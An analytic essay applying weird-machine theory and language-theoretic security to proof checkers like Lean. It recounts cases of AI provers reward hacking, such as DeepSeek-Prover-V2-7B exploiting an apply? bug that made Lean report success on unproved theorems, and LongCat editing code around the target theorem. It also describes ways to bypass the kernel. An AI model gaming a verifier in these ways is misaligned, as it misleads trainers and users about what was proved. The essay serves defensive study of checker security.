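# Weird machines and language-theoretic security applied to proof checkers

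## Proof checkers and proofs from untrusted sources

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language, in enough detail that a computer can check each step against the rules of logic. Leonardo de Moura introduced the proof assistant Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as the most popular one among mathematicians. Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light are older. All four contain a proof checker, which reads a proof and accepts or rejects it.

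For most of their history, proof checkers read proofs from people who wanted the proofs to be right. Much of the input now comes from AI systems, and some of it exploits faults in the checker. Computer security has long dealt with programs that receive such input, and two of its ideas may apply to proof checkers. A "weird machine" is an unintended computer within a program, which crafted input can operate. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a set of design rules meant to prevent weird machines. Whether either idea applies to a proof checker depends on what input the checker reads and who wrote that input.

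### One theorem, from text to verdict

Take the statement that one plus one is two. A Lean user can write it, with its proof, on a single line:

`theorem one_add_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement comes after the first colon. `by rfl` calls a tactic, a small program that builds a proof. This one tries to show that the two sides are the same once computed.

Lean's parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, any command may define new notation, which is available from the next command on. So the meaning of `1 + 1` depends on everything above it in the file and everything the file imports.

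The elaborator, a much larger program, then translates the tree into Lean's core language. It determines that the numerals are natural numbers, looks up which operation `+` stands for, and runs the tactic. Users can write their own tactics and elaborator extensions, and this code runs during the build with access to the file system. The elaborator produces a proof term, which is the fully explicit proof. In this example, the term is essentially `Eq.refl (1 + 1)`, where `Eq.refl` is the rule that anything equals itself.

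The proof term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes the procedure. The kernel checks that the name is new and the statement is well formed. Then it infers what the term proves and compares that with the user's claim. Our term proves `1 + 1 = 1 + 1`, while the claim is `1 + 1 = 2`. These differ as text, so the kernel tests whether they are definitionally equal by computing both statements as far as it needs to and checking whether the results match. They match, so the theorem enters the environment, the table of everything accepted so far, and later proofs can cite it without rechecking it. At the end, Lean saves the module's additions to that table in a compiled `.olean` file, which uses the same layout as the terms in memory so that another run can load it directly.

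A reader has to trust the components whose failure could make the verdict wrong, which are usually called the trusted computing base. Tactics fall outside it because the kernel should reject any nonsense they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the logic itself, the kernel's code, the operating system and the hardware as parts of the base. A separate checker adds the compiler for its own language and, usually, a library for arithmetic on large numbers. According to the guide, the short list holds only for proofs exported to a separate program, a condition that people often leave out. Anyone who relies on Lean's own report of success is also trusting the parser and the elaborator.

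A person still has to check what the theorem statement means, whichever checker is used. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which one extra line above the theorem makes `+` on natural numbers mean multiplication. Lean then accepts `1 + 0 = 0`. This is not a kernel error, since the term correctly proves that one times zero is zero. The standard tools of the time did not flag the example either.

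### Why a small checker can be enough

The arrangement rests on the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who created Automath, an early proof-checking system. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes it as storing the low-level proof in full so that an independent program can check it later. He quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's definition, under which the proof may be several megabytes long, but the verifying program only has to check whether it always follows a small number of logical rules. It doesn't matter to the person running the checker whether a research group, a buggy script or a neural network found the proof.

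*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. The paper puts the system's trusted computing base at under 2,700 lines. Lean's kernel has more to do, since it must process inductive types that refer to one another, track a hierarchy of universes, and do arithmetic on number literals.

Concentrating trust in the kernel also makes a kernel error more damaging. `False` is the proposition with no proof, and it logically implies every proposition. Once a kernel has accepted a proof of `False`, even one deep in an imported file, a sender can use it to prove any statement with a one-line proof.

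The de Bruijn criterion addresses accidental errors. A faulty tactic emits wrong terms more or less at random, and even a kernel with a soundness bug will reject nearly all of them. But someone who knows about the bug will send a term that exploits it. In 2016, the logician Andrej Bauer's blog Mathematics and Computation noted that the design requirements for formal proofs are completely different in adversarial situations, such as proof-carrying code.

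### Who sends the proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sorts proofs into honest and malicious, and counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible for deciding which checks to run, but the malicious group is too broad for studying what goes wrong inside a checker. It includes both automated searches that find a flaw by accident and people who look for one deliberately, and the two have different means. Separating them gives three kinds of sender, counting honest ones.

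| Sender | Source text | Compiled files | Exported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative user | Writes it, with honest mistakes | Only what a normal build produces | Only what a normal export produces |
| Search rewarded for acceptance | Writes some or all of it, including code that runs during the build | Whatever that code can reach | Whatever terms its source can be made to yield |
| Deliberate attacker | Writes all of it | Can forge them byte by byte | Can write them by hand, without running Lean |

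Lean was developed with cooperative users in mind. In September 2023, *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) showed that a few lines of metaprogramming, which is code that manipulates Lean's own data, could put a bogus proof of `False` into the environment without the kernel checking it. Lean assumed that anything in the environment had already been checked, and the command that lists a theorem's axioms reported none. Mario Carneiro, who co-founded Lean's mathematical library, had known of the trick for some time. He did not consider it a soundness bug, since it bypasses the check and leaves the logic alone. He saw a proof assistant as a kind of compiler, whose output a separate small program should check in its own process. Kevin Buzzard, who leads an effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, was unconcerned. He wrote that in mathematics "there is absolutely no motivation to cheat",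 and added that it would be interesting when language models discovered that they could. Three days after Limperg's post, the developers released lean4checker, a tool that replays compiled files through the kernel.

A prover trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward only when Lean accepts its output, so exploiting a hole in the check earns the same reward as proving the theorem. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a 2025 report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had exploited such a hole in `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a lemma that fits. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the tactic left a hidden placeholder in place of the proof. A mismatch in universe levels then suppressed the usual warning, and Lean reported success although no theorem had passed the kernel. The developers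 have since fixed the bug.

Rute points out that this can happen without anyone intending it, because a system trying millions of things will hit a bug by chance and then learn to repeat it. Chris Bailey, who wrote one of the separate checkers for Lean, replied in the same thread that replaying everything from scratch is too slow for a training loop, which partly explains why trainers settle for weaker checks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover (2026)* reports severe reward hacking under such checks. Its pipeline verified that the Lean code compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. The team wrote a lightweight parser to inspect the submitted proofs for cheating, added it to the reward, and resumed training from step 80, after which the cheating largely disappeared.

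A deliberate attacker can bypass the elaborator. In August 2026, after a kernel bug that only metaprograms could reach, some users suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, called the suggestion misguided: "Soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component refusing to build a bad term." He pointed out that an attacker can write `.olean` files directly or modify memory. Possible motives include academic fraud by "a scientist with more ambition than scruples" (Limperg's example) and a bounty paid for proofs (Rute's).

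### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The size of proofs changed first. Lean's main library, written by more than 700 contributors, has 2.5 million lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Buzzard, asked to look at it, put the code in a sandbox before compiling it because, as he explains in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. His own machine ran out of memory, so he finished the job on a borrowed one with 96 cores. By late November six checkers had accepted a 17.4-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. No human had read it, according to the headline of Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). When the checker is in doubt, nobody can verify a proof of that size by reading it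 instead.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which carry prizes he offered. A model solves a problem by submitting a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. No referee grades the proof, so the benchmark has to be designed for a submitter that cheats. Only source text leaves the container where the model works, so the model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, then builds the submission in a sandbox and replays the proof outside it. Adamczewski and Bloom list the attacks this is meant to stop, including code that runs at compile time, redefined concepts, unauthorized axioms and declarations that skip the kernel. They still trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. The Lean manual recommends the same procedure for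 "proof marketplaces" and "high-reward proof competitions".

That leaves the kernel as the obvious target, and in the summer of 2026 AI systems proved good at attacking it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of July 22, describes a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The note reasonably plays down the bug, since exploiting it requires a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's own process, and such a program could use more direct attacks. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no placeholders, and the official kernel accepted it because of a different bug. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, reported that bug like any other software vulnerability and quoted de Moura: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness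 bugs in the kernels." By October, his *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) described AI agents as a routine source of vulnerability reports.

### Is theorem proving adversarially robust?

Von Hippel and Dougherty, who both work on proofs about software, had argued before that summer that interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust. They doubted that a formal proof could serve as an easy guarantee on the output of an untrusted AI. First, an AI can adopt an axiom that makes the proof easy but the result useless, such as a non-constructive axiom when the user needs an algorithm to run. Second, proof assistants have official back doors. In ACL2, a prover based on the language Lisp, declaring a "trust tag" is enough to obtain a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. They reject careful reading by colleagues as a safeguard, because the colleague should be presumed to be an AI inclined to reward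 hacking. Third, proof assistants have soundness bugs. The public tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed issues labelled "false". They admitted that they could not yet name a case in which an obscure proof of `False` had contributed to someone's mistaken confidence, but they expected such cases to become more likely.

The main reply in the discussion accepted the facts but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. The commenter wrote that proof assistants are much closer to robust than any other system one might train an AI against, and that Lean needed more effort but faced no fundamental difficulty. The commenter considered running arbitrary code at compile time the glaring hole and said the kernel had no known holes. As precautions, the commenter wrote the top-level statements with as little AI help as possible and looked through AI-written code for custom elaborators.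 Von Hippel and Dougherty largely agreed, and had themselves named "hardened proof cores" as part of the way forward. The commenter later pointed out Comparator.

Events in July 2026 showed that the remark about the kernel was wrong. The rest of the reply has held up better, since Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug within days and the sandboxed check closes the compile-time hole. But the sandbox only protects the machine on which the proof is built. The kernel still receives terms chosen by the sender.

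Von Hippel and Dougherty mention LangSec once, in a footnote. They apply it to Pollack-consistency, the requirement that the text a prover displays should not mislead users about what has been proved. The same idea applies more strongly to what a prover reads, which raises the question of whether the rules for programs that read hostile input also apply to proof checkers.

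## What a weird machine is, and what one would be in a proof checker

The term "weird machine" comes from people who write exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program do what an attacker wants. Sergey Bratus, Michael Locasto, Meredith Patterson, Len Sassaman and Anna Shubina explained the idea in *Exploit Programming* (2011), where they described writing an exploit as a form of programming. In their account, the exploit runs on the vulnerable software, and its instructions are the operations that a bug lets an input trigger.

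*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) gives return-oriented programming as one of the starkest examples of a weird machine. Suppose a program copies a line of text into a space for 64 characters without checking the length. A longer line spills into neighboring memory, where the program keeps the address of the code it will run next. The attacker replaces that address with a list of addresses, each belonging to a fragment of the program's own code. The processor runs the fragments in order, so the data the attacker sent work as a program.

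### Dullien's definition

Dullien found that people used the term "weird machine" loosely, and he defined it formally in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. His definition starts with the intended machine, which is what the programmer meant to build. He describes it as a finite-state machine with a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state and the output for every input. The actual program imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, with varying success. The definition needs an intended machine because nobody can call a program faulty without some idea of what a correct one would do.

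His example is a small server that stores secrets. Each message contains a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If the password is already in use, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. It can hold 5,000 pairs.

The specification also includes security properties, which are statements that hold for the intended machine and that an attacker tries to violate in the real program. For the server, the property is that someone who does not know a password can only guess. Dullien formalizes this as a game in which a defender stores a random pair and an attacker sends *n* messages in total. The chance that the server ever prints the defender's secret must be at most *n*/2³².

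A computer running the server has many more possible states than the intended machine. Some, such as memory holding seven stored pairs, represent a state of the intended machine, and Dullien calls these sane. Others are transitory and occur between one sane state and the next, such as when the program has written a password but not yet its secret. From a transitory state, the program must reach the next sane state before it prints anything, whatever input it receives. All other states are weird, such as memory in which two entries share a password, since the intended machine never stores the same password twice.

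A program can enter a weird state through a programming mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program. It normally keeps running, and applies the code that the programmer wrote for sane states to the weird one. Each further input changes the state in ways nobody planned. The resulting computing device is the weird machine, and the sender's inputs are its instructions. The weird machine stops when the program returns to a sane or transitory state.

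An exploit is a program for the weird machine that violates a security property. Writing one involves steering the target into a suitable sane state, moving it into a weird state, and sending inputs that violate the property. People had often argued that a bug was serious by proving that its weird machine was Turing-complete, meaning it could run any computation. Dullien considers the violated property a better test, since a weird machine that can only print the secret is still dangerous.

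### Two versions of the same server

Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the pairs in a flat array and searches it from the start. The other is faster and uses linked lists, in which each entry holds a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. He then assumes, unrealistically, that the attacker can stop the program at any moment, flip one bit anywhere in memory outside seven protected cells, and let the program continue.

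This is enough to break the list version, with nine messages and one flipped bit. By storing and retrieving pairs in a certain order, the attacker places one of his own entries directly before the defender's and knows which address leads to it. He flips a bit in that address so that it points one cell too far, and the server misreads the entry. It treats the attacker's secret as a password, and it treats the cell two places later, which holds the defender's password, as the address of another entry. When the attacker sends his own secret as a password, the server finds a match and deletes the misread entry, which overwrites the defender's password with an address from the server's list of free cells. In the example this address is 12. The attacker then sends 12 as a password, and the server prints the defender's secret. The server's code runs in its normal order throughout, so a defense against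 hijacked control flow would not have helped.

The same attacker gains nothing against the array version. Most flips change a stored password or secret and leave a state that ordinary messages could also have produced. An attacker who knows the password could have retrieved the pair and stored it again in altered form. If he does not know it, the altered password is just as hard to guess. Two types of flip lead to weird states, one of which is the duplicate password, but from there the server can only stay in the same sort of state or return to a sane one. Dullien proves that an attacker who cannot flip bits can imitate any of these attacks with at most 10,000 extra messages. The proof assumes that the array version is secure when nobody flips bits. So a program can enter a weird state and still be safe, and whether it is safe can depend on the choice of data structure.

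### A definition based on behavior

Paykin and colleagues object that programmers rarely think in state machines, and that Dullien's intended machine exists mainly in the programmer's head. They instead start from a written program in a high-level language whose rules already exclude certain behavior, and compare it with its compiled form.

V is the source program and V↓ is its compiled form. Each runs in a context, which is the surrounding code and input, and B(…) is the resulting behavior. A context A is an exploit of V if there is no source-level context C for which B(C[V]) corresponds to B(A[V↓]). The weird machine is the collection of behaviors that such exploits produce. In one of the paper's examples, the source program takes an integer and looks up the user with that number in a database, but the compiled version pastes the input into the query as text. Someone who types a number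 followed by a condition that is always true receives the whole table, which no integer could have produced.

The two definitions sometimes classify the same program differently. According to Paykin and colleagues, a C program that relies on operations the C standard leaves undefined, but does nothing harmful, is an exploit under Dullien's definition. It is not one under theirs, because they look only at what the program ends up doing. Their definition also has odd results. They describe an attack that makes a login routine print its built-in password, and conclude that it is not an exploit because the attacker's code could have printed the same characters by itself.

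### The definition applied to a checker

Neither paper applies its definition to a proof checker. Dullien mentions only that Julien Vanegue had used the term for proof-carrying code. The application below is therefore an inference from the two definitions.

The states of a proof checker's intended machine are environments in which every declaration has a derivation, a chain of steps that the logic allows. The machine takes a new declaration and its proof term as input. If the term is a correct proof, the machine adds the declaration and reports success. Otherwise it reports failure and leaves the environment unchanged. The security property is that every accepted statement has a derivation, and a weird state is an environment that contains a declaration without one.

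A toy checker shows how this can happen. Its proofs are numbered lines, and each line needs a justification. One rule is that anything implies itself. Another is modus ponens, which allows the step from "A implies B" and A to B. A line may cite only lines above it. The programmer, however, has made a small mistake, and the checker tests whether the cited number is at most the current one instead of whether it is smaller. A line can therefore cite itself, and the checker accepts this proof:

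```
1. False → False     (anything implies itself)
2. False             (modus ponens, lines 1 and 2)
```

Line 1 is correct. For line 2, modus ponens requires "False implies False", which is on line 1, and `False`, which is on line 2 itself. The checker finds both and accepts. While it was checking line 2, its table already contained that line, unjustified. In a correct checker this would have been a transitory state, because the line would have to be justified or removed before the verdict. Here the state is weird because the line stays in the table without being justified.

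After that, the sender needs no other bug. Line 3 can state that `False` implies Goldbach's conjecture, by the ordinary rule that a contradiction implies everything. Line 4 then derives the conjecture from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens. The code that checks both lines is correct, but it works on a table that should not exist. Dullien describes the instructions of most weird machines as unwieldy, since the attacker has to discover them by experiment. A broken proof checker's instructions are easier to use because they are the rules of logic, which are documented in its manual.

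This two-line file is also an exploit under the behavioral definition. If we treat the logic as the source language and the checker as the compiled program, the checker returns a verdict on the file that no derivation leads to.

### Hard cases

Some proofs make a checker do an enormous amount of work without breaking any rule. Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, includes an AI-written proof that exactly 11 positive integers below 1,000 have three divisors. The proof uses `rfl`, so Lean has to compute the answer, which took minutes and about 17.8 gigabytes of memory. This was too much for one tester's laptop, but the proof passed on a larger machine. No weird state occurs here, since every intermediate step is on the way to the correct verdict. It is less clear how to classify running out of memory. Paykin and colleagues count it as an exploit if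 the source language assumes unlimited memory, but it does not violate a checker's security property, because a checker that crashes has not accepted anything.

A wrong rule in the logic itself does not count either, although its effects can be just as bad. Suppose the toy checker's manual did allow a line to cite itself. The two-line proof would then be a derivation under the official rules, and the checker would be imitating its intended machine perfectly. Adding "the checker never accepts `False`" as a second security property would not help, because Dullien requires every security property to be true of the intended machine, and this one would not be. The fault is in the design of the logic, and an independent checker built from the same manual would repeat it. The distinction is hard to make when the manual is incomplete, because then nobody can be certain which machine the developers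 intended.

A bad proof of a true statement is harder to classify. The faulty toy checker would also accept a line that states "1 + 1 = 2" and cites itself as justification. If the environment records only statements, the checker reaches a sane state by an illegitimate route, much as the array server does after a harmless bit flip. If the environment also stores proof terms, as Lean's does, the state is weird, but the security property still holds. Either way, the checker has a soundness bug, because the next sender can use the same route to get a false statement accepted.

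A proof checker's state includes its caches as well as its environment. To save time, a kernel caches its earlier answers about definitional equality. If a wrong answer gets into the cache, the checker is in a weird state before it has accepted anything false. Lean has had a bug of this type. The sender can exploit the wrong entry only if a later declaration can make the kernel look it up. A definition restricted to bad declarations in the environment would be too narrow because it would exclude this case.

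Memory corruption is the clearest case, and it can happen in a checker too, for instance when a wrong reference count makes Lean free an object still in use. Dullien's positive result about arrays does not carry over to checkers. His array server survives a flipped bit because users may store any pair they like, so the attacker could have stored the altered pair anyway. In a checker, users may store only what they can prove. A single flipped bit in the checker's environment, its table of accepted statements, could turn "1 + 1 = 2" into "1 + 1 = 3", and no legitimate input can produce that state. Storing the environment in a simple array would not prevent this.

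### How much programming a false proof needs

The attack on the list server required several inputs in the right order, each preparing for the next. Attacking the toy checker took one bad line, after which a proof of any other statement is two lines long, so the sender has little left to program.

The same holds for most soundness bugs, even those that do not yield `False` directly. If a checker accepts "1 + 1 = 3", the sender can combine it with a correct proof that 1 + 1 is not 3 to derive `False`. An exception would be a bug that only allows statements that the logic can neither prove nor refute. In standard set theory, one such statement is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. A checker that wrongly accepted it would violate the security property, but the weird machine would be much weaker, because the sender could derive only what follows from adding the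 hypothesis as an axiom.

The programming happens before the false acceptance. Exploiting a cache bug may take several harmless declarations that fill the cache in the right way, followed by one that uses the bad entry. This corresponds to the setup stage in Dullien's account. Because the fault can depend on this sequence, checking each declaration by itself in a fresh process might not reproduce it.

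The term "weird machine" adds nothing to "soundness bug" for the toy checker, where someone wrote the wrong comparison and the checker accepts `False`. It is more useful for faults that do their damage in stages. "Soundness bug" refers to the wrong verdict, while Dullien's vocabulary also covers the state in between, when the cache or the memory is already wrong but no false theorem has appeared yet. A developer who finds such a state has to judge whether anyone could get from there to a false theorem. Security professionals have a poor record on such judgments. Dullien cites a bug in the Apache web server and random bit flips in hardware, which much of the profession thought were useless to attackers until someone exploited them.

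### An exploit that nobody planned

Dullien writes about attackers, but he defines an exploit as an input with a certain effect, whatever anyone intended. Even in his security game, the attacker chooses only a probability distribution over machines that send the messages, not the individual messages. A language model that samples proofs, such as the DeepSeek prover that exploited `apply?`, is not very different.

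*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two models trained to write Lean proofs, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The small model solved 13 that the large one had missed. The original version of the paper presented this as "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". It noted that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number, while the large model did not, and it included two of the proofs in an appendix.

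The day after the release, a Lean user pointed out that both proofs contained `apply?` and hardly anything else of substance. This tactic is meant for people still working on a proof. If none of its suggestions completes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

The discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive explains why the warning did not appear. In Lean 4.12.0 and earlier, `apply?` inserted a "synthetic" placeholder, the kind that Lean itself uses after it has reported an error. Here Lean had reported no error, but it still suppressed the errors that came afterwards. `Cardinal.toNat` then caused such an error by introducing a universe level (an index that Lean uses to rank types) that did not occur in the theorem's statement. The kernel rejected the theorem, but Lean did not display the rejection. The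 build finished successfully without the theorem in the environment.

Neither ingredient would have earned a reward alone. A user who tried `apply?` by itself in Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, got the usual warning. Thomas Zhu, who had first argued that a separate bug in Lean was a coincidence, changed his mind about the role of `Cardinal.toNat` and concluded that the small model had discovered and exploited the combination. Jason Rute had raised a good objection to this reading, which was that the model should have used the trick far more often if it could "solve everything". Another participant suggested that training had not gone on long enough, which seems plausible, since a model that had only half learned the trick would use it infrequently. Nobody at DeepSeek seems to have planned it, given that the team printed the faulty proofs as examples of the model's skill.

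This fault had little effect on the headline results. Only one of the 439 solutions DeepSeek published for miniF2F, another benchmark, had it. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, ran all 49 submitted Putnam proofs through a stricter checker, and they passed. He lowered the count to 47, but only because two of the formal problem statements were too easy.

DeepSeek later revised the paper. According to August 2025 posts in the Zulip Chat Archive, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the 7B model used the bug to pass several Putnam problems, but maintains that the behavior does not appear in the 671B model's outputs. One poster doubted the second claim. The faulty miniF2F proof had disappeared from the published solutions, and the large model's score in the matching category had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17, which suggests that the large model had written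 the proof. *Prover Agent* (2025) takes its DeepSeek figures from the revised version, in which the bug is fixed.

The small model still had the habit. In August 2026, *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* described another of the model's proofs, in which a chain of tactics falls back on `apply?` when the others fail. A scan for the word `sorry` had missed it. When the researchers removed the `apply?` branch, the proof no longer compiled.

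Rute first called this a soundness bug, then withdrew the term when Patrick Massot replied that it refers to the kernel. Massot was right, because the kernel had rejected the theorem and its environment never entered a weird state. But DeepSeek's reward did not come from the kernel alone. A member of the team behind the previous model explained that its verifier had relied on Lean's warning messages, and he expected the new one to do the same. If the intended machine is the whole pipeline, which should reward only theorems that the kernel has accepted, then the model did find an exploit. The weird machine it used was weak, because a theorem that is missing from the environment cannot be used in a later proof. By contrast, once a kernel accepts `False`, every later proof can cite it.

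Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault on the same boundary, which makes Lean 4.33.1 display blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The researchers found the cause, a bug in a low-level function for cutting up strings, while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. They state that it is not a kernel soundness issue, though it has much the same effect on a reader who relies on the checkmarks.

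In response to the DeepSeek case, *LeanTree* (2025), a tool for proof search, disables `apply?` by default. Dullien compares such defenses to forbidding one idiom in a programming language, since an attacker can usually find another way to write the same program. He prefers defenses that detect a bad state and stop. SafeVerify, the tool that Tsoukalas used, comes closer to this. It compares the compiled submission with a reference statement, and for the faulty miniF2F proof it reported that the theorem was missing, without needing a rule about `apply?`.

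Asking Lean which axioms a theorem uses is a weaker test. In version 4.19.0, a separate bug made the `#print axioms` command report that a theorem depended on no axioms when the kernel had never accepted the theorem. This bug may be why *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* dates the `apply?` fault to versions before 4.20.0, much later than the Lean users did.

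## The rules of language-theoretic security, and the computation a proof can demand

LangSec comes from the same group of researchers who described exploits as programs for a weird machine. An exploit reaches its target as input. In December 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* to stop exploits at that point. They treat the inputs a program should accept as a formal language, or set of strings, and the code that reads input as a machine that decides which strings belong to the set. When that decision is too hard for programmers to get right, they expect the program to stay insecure no matter how much it is tested.

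### The rules

Sassaman and colleagues derive two principles. The first treats computing power as a privilege, like access to a file. Designers should keep an input language as simple as the task allows and give its parser only the power that the language requires. The second requires all programs that read the same data to interpret it identically. Web software used to violate this principle when reading certificates, the files used to prove a site's identity. An attacker could put several site names into one certificate. The OpenSSL library returned only the first name, which was the attacker's own site, while Internet Explorer also accepted the certificate for the banks listed after it.

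*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, turned the principles into working rules. An explicit grammar should define the acceptable input and be as simple as possible, at most "deterministic context-free" (explained below). A dedicated parser should check the whole input against the grammar before any other code uses it, and reject whatever does not conform. The paper also names seven errors that break these rules, with examples of bugs from well-known software.

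| Error | What the developers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | Scattered input checks through code that already acts on the input | The web framework Rails forgot to filter dots from file paths, which left the operating system to decide what a request could reach |
| Non-minimalist input-handling code | Gave the input code more power than the task needs | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted scripts in a general-purpose language, and attackers could run their own code |
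| Input language more complex than deterministic context-free | Chose a format in which one part's validity depends on distant parts | An image format with commands for moving the drawing position allowed writes to arbitrary places in Adobe Reader's memory |
| Differing interpretations of the input language | Used two parsers that disagree | Android's signature checker and its installer read the same package differently, so the phone installed contents that nobody had verified |
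| Incomplete protocol specification | Left cases undefined | An obsolete protocol for agreeing on keys did not settle when part of a key could travel unencrypted |
| Overloaded field | Gave one field two meanings | In the time protocol NTP, the field that selects a key could also signal that no authentication was required |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | Went on working with malformed input | In the Heartbleed bug, OpenSSL processed requests whose stated length was longer than their contents |

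The last row contradicts famous advice in the specification of TCP, one of the Internet's basic protocols, which told implementers to be liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues concede that this helped programs work together. But each program tolerated different mistakes, so different programs could interpret the same message differently.

In *Curing the Vulnerable Parser*, Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues (2017) turn the rule about checking first into a program structure called the Recognizer. Only the parser reads the raw bytes. It builds a data object from input that matches the grammar, and passes the object to the rest of the program only once it is complete. They admit that a strict grammar leaves out features that some users of the format may want, and that errors may remain deeper in the program's logic.

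### Why the limit is deterministic context-free

LangSec measures the complexity of a language on the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them. At the bottom are regular languages, such as lists of numbers separated by commas, which a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Such a machine cannot check parentheses nested to unlimited depth because it would have to keep track of an unlimited number of open ones. A machine with a stack can do this by adding a mark for each opening parenthesis and removing one for each closing parenthesis. A language is deterministic context-free if a stack machine can recognize it without guessing. The data format JSON is roughly at this level.

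A stack machine has to guess to recognize some other context-free languages, such as the even-length palindromes (*abba*, for example). Reading from left to right, it has to store the first half and match it against the second, but nothing in the string marks the middle. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) mistakenly equates deterministic grammars with unambiguous ones. These palindromes have a grammar that allows only one parse of each string, yet a stack machine can't recognize them deterministically.

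Context-sensitive languages come next, and recognizing them can take memory proportional to the input. Sassaman and colleagues class most network protocols as context-sensitive, because a length field in one part of a message determines the structure of another part. Recognizing the languages at the top of the hierarchy takes a Turing machine, which may run forever on a string that is not in the language.

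Momot and colleagues draw the line at deterministic context-free languages because of the second principle. If two parsers must agree on every input, there should be a way to test whether they do. For two machines with finitely many states, an easy test is to list every pair of states they can reach together on the same input. The number of pairs is finite, so the test ends, and the machines are equivalent if no reachable pair has one machine accepting and the other rejecting. With a stack there are infinitely many situations to compare, and nobody knew whether a program could always decide equivalence for deterministic stack machines until Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that one could. He showed that whenever two such machines are equivalent, a finite proof of this exists in a certain formal system. A program can therefore search both for such a proof and for a string on which the machines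 disagree, and one of the two searches must succeed. Momot and colleagues consider the method hardly practical for software developers.

Once stack machines are allowed to guess, no method can decide whether any two of them are equivalent. The standard argument relies on the halting problem. A complete run of any computer program can be written as a string, with a snapshot of the memory after every step. A guessing stack machine can recognize all the strings that are *not* a correct record of the program running and stopping. It guesses where the mistake is, stores one snapshot on its stack, and compares it with the next. (Every second snapshot is written backwards, because a stack returns symbols in reverse order.) The machine accepts every string exactly when the program never stops, since only then is there no correct record to reject. A method for deciding whether this machine is equivalent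 to one that accepts everything would therefore also decide whether the program halts, which is impossible in general.

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* notes that containment, the related question of whether one parser accepts everything that another accepts, is undecidable even for deterministic languages. This matters in practice because people often want to know that a new, stricter parser accepts nothing that the old one rejected.

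### Evidence from ordinary software

To estimate how much the rules would help, Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 security bugs that OpenSSL's developers had fixed or received reports of between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that a design free of the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 of those 35 to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. The other 12 of the 47 mostly involved cryptography or concurrency.

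These are judgments made in hindsight by advocates of the rules, and the categories overlap. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* lists Heartbleed under permissive processing. Bratus and colleagues, four of whom also wrote that earlier paper, use the bug to illustrate both context-sensitive formats and the premature use of data. The survey also contains no bug that its authors blamed on an input language above the deterministic context-free level. It is therefore much stronger evidence for validating input completely than for keeping the input language weak.

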